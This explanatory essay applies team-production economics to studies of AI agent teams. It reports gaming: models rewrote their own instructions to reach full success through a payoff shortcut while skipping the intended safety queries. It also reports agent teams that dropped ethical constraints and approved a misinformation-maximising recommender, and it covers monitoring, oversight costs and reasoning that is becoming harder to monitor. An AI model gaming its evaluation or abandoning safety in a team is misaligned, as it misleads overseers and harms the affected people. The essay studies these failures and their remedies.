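Prompting agents to look for culprits cut the output of healthy teams by 37.5 percent. Their members treated ordinary delays as somebody's failure, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. The prompt helped most against saboteurs who misplaced ingredients, whose damage shows up several steps later. On these figures, for an operator worried only about such saboteurs, the prompt's gains would outweigh the losses in healthy teams only if more than about 59 percent of teams contained one.

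Teammates named the saboteur in at least 88 percent of episodes, whatever it was doing, so noticing it was not the main difficulty. When it misplaced ingredients, they named it in 97 percent of episodes, but in only 31 percent did a single message both name it and describe what had gone wrong. In most of these episodes they kept repeating the same request.

Monitoring could do less in this experiment than in the 1972 theory. Heo and colleagues fixed the saboteur's behaviour, so accusations could not deter it, and its teammates had no power to remove it. Alchian and Demsetz's monitor can deter shirkers and remove them. The loss in healthy teams still supports their preference for a specialist monitor, but for a different reason. These agents watched each other so much that their cooking suffered, while Alchian and Demsetz worried that team members would watch too little.

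### A named safety lead

Teams of agents can also go wrong without a saboteur. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten tasks called for business proposals, in scenarios based on US federal enforcement actions against companies. The other two called for software: a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and a news recommender. The teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics, which meant avoiding harmful proposals, missed sepsis cases and misinformation. The ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, depended on the model:

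| Task | Ethics gap with Claude Opus 4.1 | With Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. Shen and colleagues found little sign of it in two OpenAI models, but these are weak counterexamples because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the instructions for working in a team.

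The Claude teams did not shirk, since they served the business goals better than single agents did. Managers had divided the work into narrow parts, and agents dropped any ethical constraint that their own part did not mention. Some agents objected, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one recommender team, an agent approved a colleague's strategy for maximising misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

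In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to close the gap in teams of one project manager and eight coders. In their version of the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The team has to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, it must treat at least 27, which brings the average to at least $1,445, so it has to choose which goal to give up.

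The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, worked in teams than when it worked alone. On the recommender task, the gap between its team and solo results was 3 points, the smallest of the five models tested. So tests of a single agent, or of a team on one task, are a poor guide to how a team will do on another task.

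Peer review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that safety was their personal responsibility did not help on the sepsis task. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, although the results were uneven for two of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements for the whole system. Even this combination closed only part of the gap for one model on the recommender task.

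Agents in ordinary teams tested the finished sepsis program, noticed harm and tried to fix it less often than single agents did. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these behaviours, the difference between teams and single agents was no longer statistically significant. The behaviours accounted for 76 percent of the improvement from a safety lead but only 6 percent of that from the document, which seems to have made the coders more cautious. They explained the gap less well on the recommender task.

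These results fit the half of the 1972 argument about specialisation, since the teams neglected safety when everyone was responsible for it. The safety lead has some of a monitor's authority, but it cannot dismiss anyone, and it did its job without a residual claim or any other stake in the result. Alchian and Demsetz gave the monitor the residual to keep it from shirking, but these agents did not appear inclined to shirk. Adding a lead restored the attention to safety that the same model already showed when it worked alone. A lead might not help if the model's own goals were bad, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

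### What human checking costs

Agents that watch other agents need checking too. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of delegation in which each handover loses 3 percent of the user's intent, so five handovers lose 14 percent and ten lose 26 percent. They conclude that at least one member of the chain must check the work against an independent source.

A person can do this, at a price. Darapaneni and colleagues write the expected cost per action as

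c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β measures how far errors spread. Set β at 1.5. If the harm is 0.3 of the review cost, the cheapest policy is to review 22 percent of actions. If it is 0.8, the figure rises to 92 percent, and if harm exceeds the review cost, the operator should review everything. This is the balance between shirking and supervision that Demsetz described in 1983. Nobody has yet measured h or β for working agents.

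Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a theory of the review cost itself. In their model, it equals

wage × feedback time ÷ experience.

Feedback time is how long the quality of the result takes to become apparent, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. The wage is multiplied by this whole period because the reviewer remains liable for the result until then, even if reading it takes minutes.

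Experience makes a reviewer quicker but also more expensive. Suppose the feedback time is two hours. A novice with an experience level of 1 and a wage of 50 costs 100. An expert with a level of 4 costs 75 at a wage of 150, but 125 at a wage of 250.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Reading that reasoning is a way to monitor inputs, and a reviewer who has to wait for outcomes instead gets feedback later.

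Checking an agent's work is worthwhile only if the task justifies the cost. Catalini and colleagues are most concerned about tasks that agents do more cheaply than people but that are too expensive for people to check. Firms will be tempted to use agents for these tasks anyway, because others bear some of the harm. Such a firm is not a full residual claimant, so Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make it bear the loss. They also warn against relying on AI reviewers, which may share the blind spots of the agents they check.

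The supply of human reviewers may shrink as well. Lawyers, for example, learn to recognise a colleague's poor work partly by doing the routine tasks that firms now give to AI agents. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. If those workers never gain the experience needed to check others' work, the cost of checking will rise while the amount of work to check grows.

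## 2025 and 2026: working out who contributed what

Alchian and Demsetz wrote in 1972 that it is hard to define or determine each team member's contribution from total output alone. These difficulties are separate, because even an observer who knows everything that happened may have no rule for dividing the result, and applying a rule takes facts the observer may not have. Research on AI agents since 2025 has encountered both problems, and better records help only with the missing facts.

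### Dividing six units between two men

In the earlier example, two workers with efforts a and b produce a + b + 0.5ab, so they produce 6 units when each effort is 2. Removing either worker would reduce output by 4, and the two losses add up to 8. Crediting each worker with the 2 units he would have produced alone leaves 2 of the 6 units uncredited.

Paying each man his marginal product fails too. When each man puts in two units of effort, one more unit from either adds 2 to output. Paying that rate for every unit would give each man 4, so the firm would owe 8 but produce only 6. As *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* argues, better measurement would not solve this problem.

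In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total. A member's Shapley value is the average of what he adds over all the orders in which the team could assemble. If one man arrives first, he adds 2 units and his partner then adds 4. If he arrives second, he adds 4. His average is 3, and so is his partner's, so the two values add up to the full 6 units.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with these four properties: the shares add up to the total, members who always add the same amount get the same share, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and a member's share of two jobs combined is the sum of that member's shares of each. Any rule with all four properties must therefore give shares of 3 and 3 here.

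Accepting the assumptions behind the Shapley value is still a choice. Efforts of 4 and 2/3 also produce 6, and the Shapley value then gives the men 4.67 and 1.33, because it splits the joint term equally regardless of effort. Dividing the output in proportion to effort would give them 5.14 and 0.86. Both divisions total 6, and no fact about the loading could show which is correct. The Shapley value also compares having each man with having no one in his place, but an employer might prefer to compare him with a likely replacement.

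Shares that add up to the total output can still give workers poor incentives. If the firm could observe effort and paid each worker his Shapley value, each would receive only half of what his effort adds to the joint term. One worker would raise his effort only to a = 1 + 0.25b, the other would do likewise, and both would choose an effort of 4/3 instead of 2.

This arithmetic assumes that someone knows the production formula and both efforts. A real employer knows neither, and cannot repeat a day's loading with one man absent. But the operator of a team of AI agents often has a record of everything they did, and can sometimes run the job again.

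### Finding the step that sank the run

When a team of agents fails, the developer wants to know which agent went wrong and where, so that she can fix it. She rarely needs a full division of credit. Researchers call the search for the error "failure attribution". An attribution system reads the log of a failed run, which lists what each agent did at each step, and names the agent and step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

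*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for the task, called Who&When. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes a run. Language models then tried to find the same errors by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent. The agent is easier to name because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may act many times in a run. A system can therefore pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

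The Who&When logs contain what the agents produced but not the instructions and messages they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that these omissions made at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases too ambiguous to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failed runs with complete logs and a way to restart each run from any point. The table shows the accuracy of attribution agents that could search the log and had the correct answer to the task.

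| What the attribution agent had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete log and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Without the correct answer, accuracy with the complete log fell to 59.1 percent for agents and 26.1 percent for steps. The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and later work has also improved the methods. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, raised the best step accuracy on the two parts of Who&When by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points.

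### Whose fault counts as the fault

These scores measure agreement with the experts' labels, so they depend on the rule the experts followed. Suppose a search agent copies the wrong date from a web page, a second agent uses it in a calculation, and a checking agent approves the answer. Either a correct search or a proper check would have saved the run. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that several steps can pass the test in this way. The Who&When protocol then selects the earliest, so the search agent is blamed. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the team could still have recovered until that agent approved the answer.

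Two steps can each bear the whole blame for a failure, just as the two workers can each claim 4 of the 6 units. Conversely, when several errors contribute and correcting only one of them would not rescue the run, no step is to blame on a strict reading. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. Each of these rules is reasonable, and developers who knew every fact about a run could still disagree about which to use.

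In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far experts disagree without a rule for choosing a single culprit. Three experts independently marked every step they held responsible in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one. The experts had different ideas of how the work should have gone. For instance, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code.

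In and colleagues conclude from this that language models score low because benchmarks accept only one answer, not because the models lack ability. They ranked the steps in each run by how many experts had marked them, and compared this ranking with one based on a model's three attempts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs by a hand-built team of agents and 0.79 on runs by automatically assembled teams. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31.

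The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because experts who may mark as many steps as they like can disagree about minor ones and still agree on the worst. When Chen and colleagues gave experts a more specific rule, the experts' independent choices of step agreed fairly well, at 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The attribution agents still found the step only about a third of the time. So at least in that test, much of the difficulty was in working out what had happened.

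### Why a complete log is not enough

A mistake often becomes visible at a later step than the one that caused it. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) explain in *CoLFA* that an early error may surface only after several agents have passed it on, or a later agent may misread correct information. Agents also correct some errors along the way. The log contains the evidence needed to distinguish these cases, but it is scattered among unrelated work and repeated text. One collection of 1,140 failed runs averages 156 steps per run. Wang and colleagues report that step accuracy on Who&When averaged around 15 percent for logs of 10 steps and fell to almost zero for logs approaching 100.

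Luo and colleagues improved on this by giving the model less to read. Their method works backwards from the final answer, following handoffs between agents and distinctive figures or phrases that recur. The model gets a detailed record of the steps that fed into the answer and a brief outline of the rest. In four tests, the method found the right step 1.84 to 3.26 percentage points more often than the most accurate of ten earlier methods, while processing 66 to 90 percent less text. Alchian and Demsetz required monitoring to be economical, and by that standard the reduction in text may matter more than the gain in accuracy.

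A log also records only what happened, but blame depends on what would have happened after a correction. The Who&When labels are experts' judgements about this, not the results of reruns. Reruns provide new evidence, but they raised step accuracy by only 3 points (last row of the table). One reason to be cautious about reruns is that AI agents do not behave identically each time. If a failed run would succeed on 30 percent of second attempts with nothing corrected, a single success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction mattered.

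### Full marks without the work

Output can mislead about who contributed what, even when the team succeeds. Malenfant also let models improve their own instructions for the game in which an agent can pay to learn which of its teammate's options is unsafe. A model reviewed its actions and scores from a batch of episodes, proposed new instructions and tested them. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while the rate at which it paid for the information fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent.

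Muse had found a shortcut. Malenfant had set up the game so that the unsafe option always had the highest visible payoff, a pattern that emerged only in the scores from many episodes. In three separate attempts, Muse arrived at the same rule of treating the top option as unsafe and taking the next one down, so no agent needed a warning.

To expose the shortcut, he kept the new instructions fixed and changed which option was unsafe. Muse's team success rate fell to 12.5 percent when danger was unrelated to payoff, and to zero when the lowest-paying option was the unsafe one. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89.1 and 100 percent of the time in the same two setups, so the task was still possible.

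Claude Opus 4.8 also produced three sets of instructions, and all of them reached 100 percent. Under one set, it queried at every opportunity and still succeeded after both changes. Under the other two, it hardly ever queried, and its success collapsed as Muse's had. An operator who saw only the results before the changes would have had no reason to prefer one set to another.

### Playing the episode again without the query

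Malenfant's remedy was to reward the query for the difference it made. His procedure plays an episode twice, once with the query and once with the agent keeping its local reward instead. The query's credit is the difference between the team's two scores, minus the query's cost and the reward the agent gave up.

The procedure also runs each episode in several versions that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so a rule such as "avoid the top option" cannot be right in all of them. A query earns credit only if the agent makes it in every version and it improves the score each time. With instructions chosen this way, Muse and Opus always queried and always succeeded under all three arrangements. Smaller models improved less, because they often failed to pass on or use what they had learned. OLMo-7B queried 99 percent of the time under the original arrangement, but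 its teams succeeded only 42 percent of the time.

Replays can also show that an agent's effort is achieving nothing. Opus kept querying at every opportunity when the unsafe option changed, so a monitor who measured its effort would have seen no change. But the share of its queries that improved the score fell from 100 percent under the original arrangement to 25 percent and then to zero. When the unsafe option has the lowest payoff, an agent that takes the option with the highest payoff will be right without a warning.

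Replay therefore helps to determine what an action contributed, but it doesn't settle how to define a contribution. Consider an episode in which each query lowers the score by 0.10 and an agent without a warning picks the unsafe option. Under the game's payoffs, the two agents together score 1.10 if both query, 0.40 if only one does and 0.70 if neither does. Removing either query lowers their joint score by 0.70, so the two credits add up to 1.40, although querying raised the score by only 0.40. The Shapley value would assign 0.20 to each query. The double counting does no harm in Malenfant's procedure, which uses the credits to choose instructions and never has to divide the score according to them.

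### Swapping a person for an AI agent

Experimenters can compare human and AI colleagues by assigning them at random, although they can't replay a person's working day. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement. The teams produced 11,024 advertisements. Independent raters judged their quality, and Ju and Aral then ran advertisements from both kinds of team on X, where they received about 5 million impressions.

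Teams with an AI agent produced 50 percent more advertisements per worker than teams without one. Their advertisements had better text but worse images, and resembled one another more. When run on X, advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

Because teammates were assigned at random, these differences are good estimates of the average effect of replacing a human teammate with an AI agent, but they don't measure the agent's share of any advertisement. For example, suppose two loaders who each supply an effort of 2 produce 6 units together. If a man who supplies an effort of 3 replaces one of them, output rises to 8. The replacement adds 2 units, but this doesn't determine how much of the 8 to credit to each man.

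Part of the effect also came from the people, who worked differently with an AI partner. They sent 56 percent more messages, made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17 percent more of the work. Teams that delegated more to the agent wrote better text, but Ju and Aral did not assign delegation at random, so the link may exist only because people who were good at giving instructions delegated more.

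The result per worker also depends on whether the AI agent counts as a worker. One person with an AI agent made about three quarters as many advertisements as two people together, which is more per person but fewer in total. That is a gain for an employer who pays per person and has plenty of other work for the second person. An employer who needs as many advertisements as possible by a deadline would do better with two people. Either employer can decide whether to replace the second person with an AI agent without settling who deserves credit for what.

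### Eight times as much code

Companies that report on their own use of AI usually have no randomly assigned comparison group. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, and the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

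The share of code that Claude writes is just as hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that this share can vary greatly depending on what one counts. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90 percent or more by including scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent figure covers only code merged for production. Neither figure measures contribution, because an engineer may decide what a program should do and review the result without writing a line of it. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. Additional code is worth less when nobody has time to review it, so the marginal product of writing depends on the amount of reviewing, as in team production.

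The company's narrower measures are more informative. In one, it gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without failing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Each model works on this task alone, like a man loading his own truck, so the speedup can be credited to that model. However, the task covers only a small part of the work. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not translate into faster training of real models.

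Another measure resembles Malenfant's replays. Anthropic went back over past failures of its claude.ai service and estimated that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. This estimate measures what one more reviewer would have added after the rest of the team had done its work. A full account would also subtract the time engineers would have spent on false alarms.

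Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic does not separate AI's own contribution to the recent improvement in its models from the contributions of computing power, data and research led by people. Better records could show what each input did, but they would not yield a unique set of percentages, because computing power and good experiments make each other more valuable.
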